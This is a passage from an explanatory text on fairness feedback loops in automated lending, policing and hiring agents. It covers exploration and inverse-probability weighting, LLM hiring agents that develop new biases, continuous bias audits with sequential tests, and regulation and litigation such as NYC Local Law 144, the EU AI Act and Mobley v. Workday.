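Once the agent stops lending to a group, it sees no new outcomes, so it never corrects an estimate that was too low. If the first five borrowers all repay, the agent overestimates the group, but it keeps lending and soon sees some defaults, which correct the estimate. Chance therefore does lasting harm only to groups the agent underestimates, and those are likely to be groups with few past records. A more realistic model would combine many features, but it could make the same mistake about a postcode or a type of employment that few past borrowers shared.

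### What it costs to find out

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means approving some applicants the agent would otherwise reject. If the lender approves a random 5% of 1,000 such applicants from group B, it gets 50 outcomes. The standard error of the estimated repayment rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or nearly 6 percentage points. The chance that the estimate again falls below 70% is only about 3%.

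The lender then has to combine these outcomes with its other records. Suppose it also has outcomes for 1,000 applicants from a group it always approves. Without weights, group B would make up only 5% of the data, although it made up half of the applicants. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving each record a weight of

w = 1 / (probability that the agent approved this person)

Each of the 50 borrowers gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so together they count as 1,000 people. One default among them counts as 20, and the effective sample size of all 1,050 records is only about 190.

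The formula fails if the probability of approval is zero, however large the dataset. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is common, because people whom experts find easy to reject never appear among the recorded outcomes. A model can only predict their outcomes by extrapolating from people who were approved, and those predictions may be wrong.

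Exploration can hurt both the lender and the borrowers. If 80% of group B repay, about 10 of the 50 borrowers will default. The lender loses money on those loans, and the 10 borrowers get a worse credit record. The lender also still rejects 950 applicants, about 760 of whom would have repaid. If only 50% of the group repay, the agent was right to be cautious, but finding that out causes about 25 defaults.

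Exploration is easier to justify when a mistake does little harm and the person can recover from it. A lender can start with small loans, choose mostly from applicants just below the cut-off, and absorb the losses without reporting the defaults to credit bureaus. An employer can offer extra interviews, which do little harm to applicants who are still rejected. In medical triage, it would be reasonable to give a random sample of low-priority patients an additional test, but not to delay urgent patients to see what happens. In the US, drawing at random from all rejected applicants is also legally safer than drawing only from one racial group.

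Lenders often try to avoid this cost through "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. If the lender extrapolates from five loans with a 60% repayment rate, it will assign everyone else a repayment rate of about 60%, and the original mistaken estimate will appear to be based on a thousand people.

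Newer methods are designed to account for this uncertainty. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive solutions don't guarantee fairness. Its method combines observed outcomes with predicted ones and uses the predictor's confidence to limit how far the measured fairness can be from the true value. In partly simulated environments, the resulting agent was about as fair and as accurate as one with access to every outcome. A lender still has to make some loans to find out whether the predictor's confidence is justified.

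### Runaway feedback in policing

When a lending agent overestimates an applicant's risk and denies the loan, there is no repayment record to correct the estimate. In policing, a mistaken estimate can produce data that seem to confirm it, because officers discover crimes only where they patrol.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback in two areas, A and B, using an urn of red and black balls. The share of red balls represents the system's estimate of area A's share of crime. Each day, a ball is drawn to decide where to send the only police officer. Red means area A and black means area B. The ball is then put back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

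If both areas have the same crime rate, the system never learns this. The share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting mix. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer only to the area with the higher rate. Each extra visit there leads to more recorded crime, which leads to more visits.

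Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The first area had 56.7% of their combined drug crime, but in the urn model it ended up with 100% of the police. Including crimes that residents report can reduce the error, because those reports don't depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of the police.

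The proposed remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If officers visit area A 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in area B. If crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute equally, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. This has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting. Ensign and colleagues filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial policing program, this way. Its predictions were still noisy, but they varied around the correct share.

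The filter assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it can't correct for biased arrests, which may be the problem with the COMPAS labels. The method could still help other agents that choose where to look, such as one that selects benefit claims for fraud investigation. The developer would need to log the probability of each choice when the agent makes it, because that probability is difficult to reconstruct later.

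### When more approvals do harm

A decision also changes the person it concerns. Someone who repays a loan usually gets a better credit score and someone who defaults gets a worse one, so lending decisions affect later applications. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied how common fairness rules affect a group's average score after one round of lending.

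In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If ρ is the probability of repayment, the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

The expected change in credit score is +30 points for a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying and −15 for one with a 60% chance. Borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when that chance is 80%. If it seeks only profit, it will therefore lend only to people who can expect to benefit.

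Demographic parity can push the bank below that point. Liu and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and found that equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, because the bank made too many loans that people couldn't repay. Equalizing only the false negative rates had about the same effect on their scores as maximizing profit. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, it lent so cautiously that none of the rules caused harm.

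Liu and colleagues proved that both fairness rules can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, depending on the circumstances, so this example doesn't show that demographic parity generally hurts the people it is supposed to help. Their model also assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score. If the bank underestimates how often a group repays, rules that increase lending to that group are more likely to help. Selective labels can cause such an underestimate, so a lender should check its estimates before concluding that it already lends enough.

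A more direct approach is to aim for the later benefit. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's expected gain while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead describes how to train a model to be as accurate as possible while meeting limits on delayed harm. Both depend on good information about what happens to people after a decision.

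### Models trained on model-written text

Language models can also affect their own training data, because developers collect text from a web that contains more and more model output. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tracked this process over successive generations of models and found that it can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities, even when the original data is unbiased.

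In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies written by people, divided equally among 28 professions. For five rounds, they then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after being shown three examples. The fairness gap in the table is an index based on how often the model correctly identified men's and women's professions, and lower is better. MMLU is the general knowledge test used earlier, on which guessing scores 25%.

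| Round | Gap, continued openings | MMLU, continued openings | Gap, three examples | MMLU, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

In the first round, the gap grew while the model's general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have missed the problem. Another common measure, how well the model predicts its training text, improved throughout, but this was misleading because the model was getting better at predicting its own writing.

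In the version with three examples, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge and identified fewer professions correctly. On a separate test of gender stereotypes, the version that continued openings ended slightly less biased than it began. The experiment is also harsher than normal training, which mixes model output with a lot of human text. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that keeping enough human data can prevent or reduce the general decline in quality.

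Bias is more likely to grow when a model exaggerates the patterns in its data. Suppose 60% of the surgeons in its training text are men. If the model reproduces that proportion, its outputs won't make the next dataset more skewed, but if it always chooses the more likely option, every surgeon it writes about will be a man. *Data Feedback Loops* found that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Agents are particularly at risk because they usually choose the more likely option.

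### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent that remembers the outcomes of earlier cases can form a feedback loop without retraining. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued that people can form false stereotypes by sticking with choices that worked early on. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models for the same behaviour in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*.

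The models acted as hiring consultants in an invented city. In each of 40 rounds they chose among four applicants, one from each of four fictional groups, and then learned whether the person they hired had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. The jobs fell into four types. One included doctors and teachers, and another included janitors and cashiers. Wu and colleagues measured segregation on a scale from 0 (each group's hires are spread evenly across the types) to 2 (each group works in only one type).

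| Who chose | Segregation score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older ones, although such models usually do better on standard bias tests. In most cases, the jobs each group ended up in changed from one run to the next, which suggests the models were reacting to early luck rather than to a stereotype from their training data. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent between runs when it answered directly, so the groups' names or the order of the applicants may have influenced it.

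Because 90% of hires succeeded whatever the models chose, they had little to gain by exploring instead of repeating earlier choices. When Wu and colleagues lowered the success rate to 10%, segregation fell, but it disappeared in only two cases. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, made little difference.

The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group in a given type of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini segregated the groups less than random choice did. But a US employer that rewarded an agent for varying the race of its hires would probably be using race in hiring decisions. The bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires if the groups really differ in their chances of success.

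Giving the models relevant information about individuals is a safer remedy, although less reliable. In a similar task about resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education reduced the segregation score by 0.70 on average, while telling them hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42.

Real recruitment agents may have similar problems. In simulations reported in *From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025), adapting a recruitment agent to its user through memory systematically introduced bias and then reinforced it. *Memories That Discriminate* warns that safety filters may miss such bias when a stored note contains no openly stereotypical phrase. An affected person may also be unable to correct the note. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a request to correct someone's records won't reach an inference that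 exists only in the agent's memory.

One precaution is to have the agent store outcomes with case counts, such as "three of five borrowers repaid," instead of conclusions about people, such as "high-risk area," which don't show how weak the evidence is.

### Why a single correction wears off

Reweighting a dataset once does not correct records added later. If a developer corrects 10,000 old records and the agent then adds 10,000 uncorrected ones each year, the corrected records make up a quarter of the data after three years.

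Repeating the same correction may not help, because selective labels, meaning outcomes recorded only for the people an agent approves, can hide the disparity. Suppose an agent lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 100 of 1,000 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. Group and repayment are unrelated in the recorded outcomes, so the reweighting formula gives every record a weight of 1 and leaves the data unchanged, even though the agent rejects 90% of group B. To see the disparity, the developer has to keep the rejected applications too and compare the groups' approval rates among all applicants.

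Feedback loops can also shrink a disparity. In the lending example, suppose the agent estimates group B's repayment rate at 72% when the true rate is 80%. Because 72% is above its 70% cut-off, the agent keeps lending to the group, and the repayment data will probably raise its estimate towards 80%. If the estimate had started at 68%, the agent would never have lent to the group and would have had no repayment data to correct the error. A correction that moves a group from just below the cut-off to just above it can therefore let new loans keep improving the estimate without further intervention.

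A feedback loop can also shrink a disparity when approvals improve people's later prospects. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Hu and Chen in which requiring equal selection rates for temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones. Wyllie and colleagues deliberately used models to make training data more representative, and in their simulations this reduced the unfairness that other feedback had caused. Both results rest on simplified assumptions. To tell whether a loop is shrinking a disparity in practice, a developer needs outcomes that don't depend on the agent's own choices, such as those from exploration.

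### What the EU requires of systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For hiring and credit systems, these requirements take effect in December 2027.

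The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. According to its introductory text, as reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to "learn".

The Act doesn't specify how much exploration is enough or how large a remaining feedback loop may be. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its weights stay fixed but its memory grows. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, models developed new biases within 40 decisions without any change to their weights, which suggests that such an agent should count. If a provider periodically retrains an agent on its past decisions, the Article 10 rules on training data also apply.

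## Repeating the audit after release

An agent that passes its release test can become unfair later even if nobody retrains it. Vendors update models, employers rewrite prompts, and different people start to apply. Someone therefore has to keep repeating the test for as long as the agent makes decisions.

### The audit cycle

Each round has six steps:

1. Log every decision and the steps that led to it.
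2. Measure the outcomes for each group at each stage.
3. Find out what caused any gap.
4. Correct the cause, or halt the agent if the harm is serious.
5. Retest the corrected agent on new cases.
6. Compensate the people whom the earlier version treated unfairly.

The later steps depend on the log. For each case, it should contain the model version, the full prompt, every tool call and its result, any memories the agent read, the score, the decision and any human override. It has to cover rejected applicants too. Applicants' protected attributes belong in a separate file that the agent can't read.

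Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the log gives these figures:

| Stage | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 800 of 1,000 | 780 of 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Agent's assessment | 400 of 800 | 382 of 780 | 0.98 |
| Extra documents received in time | 360 of 400 | 267 of 382 | 0.78 |
| Interview decision | 180 of 360 | 134 of 267 | 1.00 |

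The agent offers interviews to 18.0% of group A and 13.4% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.74. Most of the gap arises when it asks for documents, so debiasing the model's scores wouldn't help. Perhaps it asks group B for more documents or sets shorter deadlines for them, and an auditor could probably tell which from the logged messages.

Equal pass rates at one stage don't prove that the stage is fair. If an earlier stage holds group B to a higher standard, the group B members who get through it are stronger on average than those from group A and should pass the next stage more often.

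Correcting the agent helps only future applicants. In the example, 115 members of group B failed at the document stage. At group A's failure rate, only about 38 would have failed, but nobody can tell from the totals which applicants make up the difference of about 77. The simplest remedy is to reopen all 115 applications.

If the job is no longer available, money may be the only remedy. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants to settle an EEOC lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company also had to invite applicants to reapply.

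### Events that should trigger an audit

An agent may change many times between two yearly audits, so some changes should trigger a check of their own.

| Change | What can go wrong | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may treat groups differently even if it is more capable | Rerun the matched sets from the release test |
| New prompt | Harmless-looking details can undo an anti-bias instruction | Run matched sets with the full new prompt |
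| New tool | It may fail more often for some groups, as when an identity check misreads certain names | Compare failures and retries by group |
| New data source | It may contain proxies or cover some groups poorly | Test for proxies and compare coverage |
| New population | Applicants may differ from those in the test data | Run the agent on their applications without letting it act |

A cluster of complaints or a large growth in the agent's memory should also trigger an audit. An employer that rents a model needs the vendor to keep the version fixed or announce changes, because otherwise the employer may not know that the model has changed.

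Matched sets suit these checks because a developer can run them before a change takes effect, while real outcomes take weeks to accumulate. But writing new cases by hand for each update is slow. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the staffing company ManpowerGroup that uses language models to write the résumés. It first creates candidates with no sign of group membership, then adds one signal at a time. Some candidates are unqualified, so the audit can also detect undeserved promotions. If a language model also ranks the candidates, Yashwant and colleagues recommend using a different family of models to write the résumés, since a model may rank résumés written in its own style higher.

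The demonstration of the system covered 100 candidates and five jobs. It included tests of 90 combinations of measure and résumé version, with a correction for multiple tests. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral résumés, so an added demographic signal can't have caused it. Someone therefore still has to investigate each warning before anyone changes the model.

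### How many decisions an audit needs

An audit of too few decisions will probably miss a real gap. For two groups of equal size with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). If the agent selects 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 people per group. If it selects 10% and 8%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1636/0.0004, or about 3,200. The impact ratio is 0.80 in both cases, but detecting the second gap takes more than eight times as many people.

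Low selection rates are normal in hiring. The plaintiffs in the Workday case, citing a company witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. An auditor can use a smaller sample by measuring an earlier stage that more applicants pass, but would then miss any bias that enters later.

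An audit also needs more applicants when the groups are unequal in size. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants, detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 40% takes about 210 people from group B and 1,890 from group A, a total of 2,100 compared with 770 for equal groups. An employer that receives 100 applications a week would need 21 weeks. Combining different jobs reaches that number sooner, but combined figures can hide gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed. A small employer may never have enough applicants and will have to rely mainly on matched sets.

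### Testing every week without constant false alarms

If an auditor tests a new, independent sample each week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the agent is fair. If the auditor instead retests all the data collected so far each week, the weekly samples overlap and the chance falls to about one in three, still far above 5%.

One solution is to divide the 5% by 52 and use a threshold of about 0.1% each week. But each weekly sample then needs about 840 people per group instead of 385 to detect the same gap.

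A sequential test is usually better because it lets the auditor check the results at any time. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the approach during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. In a simple version for hiring, the auditor pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B who applied for the same job at about the same time, and ignores pairs in which both got the same decision. If the agent treats the groups equally, the successful applicant in each remaining pair is equally likely to come from either group. If the selection rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, only the applicant from A is selected in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all pairs, and only the applicant from B in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The successful applicant therefore comes from group A in 60% of the remaining pairs.

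The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each time only A's member advances, and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 each time only B's does. The auditor raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If there is no bias, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the score.

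To detect bias in either direction, the auditor keeps a second score with the multipliers swapped and raises the alarm level to 40. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the alarm comes after about 370 pairs on average, although it can take far more or far fewer. The ordinary test needs 385 people per group, allows only one look at the data and misses this gap one time in five. Monitoring more groups or stages requires higher alarm levels.

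The method is slow to detect a bias that starts late. While the agent is fair, the score tends to shrink, and after 500 pairs that differ it would typically be about 0.00004. If a bias then appeared, the score would have to climb from there to the alarm level. Auditors can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as CUSUM. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, because false alarms will eventually occur, but an alarm level of 1,000 keeps them at least 1,000 differing pairs apart on average.

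### Five years of hiring in Barcelona

The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency shows how much an audit's findings depend on when and where the auditor looks. Galdón-Clavell divided the agency's work into seven stages. The agency receives a vacancy and assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms. A commercial platform, TalentClue, runs the search and returns matching profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

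Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job looked quite different.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
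| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did about as well as men in low-paid and part-time work but worse in better-paid and full-time work. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

Galdón-Clavell couldn't determine the cause. The data doesn't include candidates' qualifications or experience, which may explain some of the gap. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, what search terms they used, or which candidates the search left out. The vendor withheld its matching and ranking logic, along with any fairness tests it had done, from both the agency and the auditor.

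The gender gap in shortlisting also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although there is no record of anyone retraining the system or trying to correct it. Over the same period, the share of candidates shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would alone have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The relative gap seems to have narrowed too, since these figures imply that the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor who examined the system only in 2017 would have reported very different results from one who examined it only in 2022.

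Galdón-Clavell concludes that organizations should monitor fairness continuously between formal audits. Galdón-Clavell's firm, Eticas, carries out audits and so has a commercial interest in that advice, but the figures support it.

### Checking individual decisions

Group totals can reveal a disparity without identifying the people it harmed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a tool that examines one decision at a time. It replaces an applicant's protected attributes and known proxies with the values of the favoured group, then has the hiring system score the applicant again. The shift in score is the original score minus the new one. The tool flags the case if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off.

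Suppose the cut-off is 70. An applicant who scores 66, and 72 after the replacement, has a shift of −6, and the tool flags the rejection. Another applicant goes from 40 to 52, a shift twice as large, but the system would have rejected this person anyway. An earlier version of the tool ignored the cut-off and looked at how much of the score came from protected features. It found the changed decisions less reliably than guessing, with an AUC of 0.265. Using the size of the shift gave an AUC of 0.963.

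Barach tested the tool on the census income data and on COMPAS, so neither test involved real hiring decisions. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the tool ranked most suspicious found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when group membership guided the choice. The result is less impressive than it looks because an auditor could list everyone harmed without the ranking. "Harmed" means that the person's second score crosses the cut-off, and the tool already calculates that score.

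The tool also requires someone to name the proxies in advance. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but left the groups unequal, because the features that Barach counted as merit also carried information about group membership.

An auditor could adapt the idea to an agent by replacing the details and rerunning the whole case, since the details might affect which searches the agent makes as well as its final score. As with matched sets, each version needs several runs.

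Barach presents the tool as a way to detect bias and doesn't recommend using it to reverse decisions automatically. That caution is sensible in US hiring, where changing a result based on race could itself be unlawful. A reviewer can instead reconsider the flagged application on its merits.

### Yearly audits in New York City

New York City has required regular audits since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't have tested Mobley's claims about either.

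The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.50 and continuing to use the tool. It also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, covered 391 employers. Galdón-Clavell reports that only 5% had posted an audit and that 96% of the posted audits gave impact ratios above 0.80. Most tools may be acceptable, but employers with bad results also have a strong reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant could use them in court. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool that the law covers. In a 2025 analysis of 116 public audits, Marissa Gerchick and colleagues described them as incomplete evaluations of bias.

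In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints poorly and reviewed compliance inaccurately (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary (reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). Employers could therefore avoid attention by disclosing nothing. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

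So few employers seem to have complied with the law that nobody knows how well yearly audits would work if they did. But better enforcement wouldn't fix some weaknesses in the law's design. An employer that updates its agent every month could use a dozen versions between audits, and the law doesn't require it to correct what an audit finds. Illinois amendments that took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice of its use, as Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes, but they don't require a yearly audit.

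### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting, documenting and analysing performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Providers must also check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements, including those on biased data and feedback loops. The duty takes effect for hiring systems in December 2027. The article doesn't specify how often to check or which fairness measures to use.

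The provider's main difficulty in meeting its duty is that its customers have much of the evidence. As Galdón-Clavell points out, employers generate the records of who applied and who made the shortlist. The Act lets them pass such data to the provider and requires them to keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short. An employer with 100 applicants from each group a month would need 32 months of records to detect a difference between selection rates of 10% and 8%, so it should keep at least the group totals for longer.

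### Mobley v. Workday

The Workday case has become a dispute over who can obtain this kind of evidence. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants over forty join. The judge saw the critical issue as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge thought common evidence could settle this, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations.

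The plaintiffs then tried to get that evidence. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its internal bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it. Workday also doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data. Its standard contract gives customers ownership of their data, so the court found that Workday doesn't control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

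Workday did less well in the next rulings. On June 22, 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal early a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

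On September 14 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argued that the three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data and work differently for each customer. If that is right, a single audit of the software wouldn't cover every employer's version.

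Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of these features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most job applications fail anyway and the people who join such a lawsuit are mostly those whose applications failed. Comparing selection rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be more informative, but that requires applicants' ages and the employers' records.

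The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. It hasn't yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### Internal or independent auditors

A company's own staff can test an agent every day and see everything about how it works, but they answer to managers who may not want to hear bad news. Lawyers would defend the privilege ruling by saying that companies test more honestly when opponents can't obtain the results, which is probably partly true. But Workday also tells the public, in a statement quoted by HRD America, that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Nobody outside the company can check that claim while the test data stays private.

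Independent auditors have less reason to hide a problem, but they may not be able to find it. In Barcelona, the auditor had five years of outcomes but no access to the platform's logic. Auditors are also less independent when the company under audit chooses and pays them, as employers can in New York.

It makes sense for internal staff to run the continuous tests and the checks after each change, and for an outside auditor to visit once a year, sample the raw logs and repeat some of the internal tests. The employer has to arrange access to the evidence before it buys the system, because usually the employer holds the outcomes and the vendor knows how the software works. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make such access a condition of purchase. Private employers could do the same, and also require the vendor to share bias tests that it hasn't placed under legal privilege.

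### Human review and automatic halts

An employer also has to decide what happens when monitoring raises an alarm. A human reviewer can recognize an unusual career or a misread document. Spending five minutes on each of 5% of 10,000 monthly applications takes about 42 hours a month. But reviewers often defer to software, and someone who reads one file at a time won't notice that an agent rejects one group slightly too often.

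An automatic halt stops the agent when that pattern appears, even if no one has noticed it. But a false alarm disrupts everyone's applications, and the recruiters who take over may be no fairer than the agent. No published trial appears to compare the two approaches in hiring.

An employer can use the sequential test to combine them. A score of 40 could send the case to a person, who investigates while the agent keeps working, and a score of 1,000 could trigger a halt. If the agent is fair, the chance of ever halting it by mistake is at most 0.2%, counting both directions. If it selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, the halt comes after about 690 pairs on average, about 320 pairs after the first alarm. If the investigation achieves nothing in that time, about 32 fewer members of group B are selected than would have been at group A's rate. An employer that finds this unacceptable can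 halt the agent at a lower score and accept more mistaken halts.

A halt can be partial. A hiring agent can continue to advance applicants while a person decides the cases it would reject. That prevents the most serious harm, although those applicants may wait longer. EU law will sometimes require more. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an organization using a high-risk system must suspend its use if the organization has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't specify whether a statistical alarm is reason enough.

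In medical triage, stopping the agent could be dangerous if staff have come to depend on it. The hospital should keep the last version that passed its audit ready to use, and practise working without the agent before an alarm makes this necessary.
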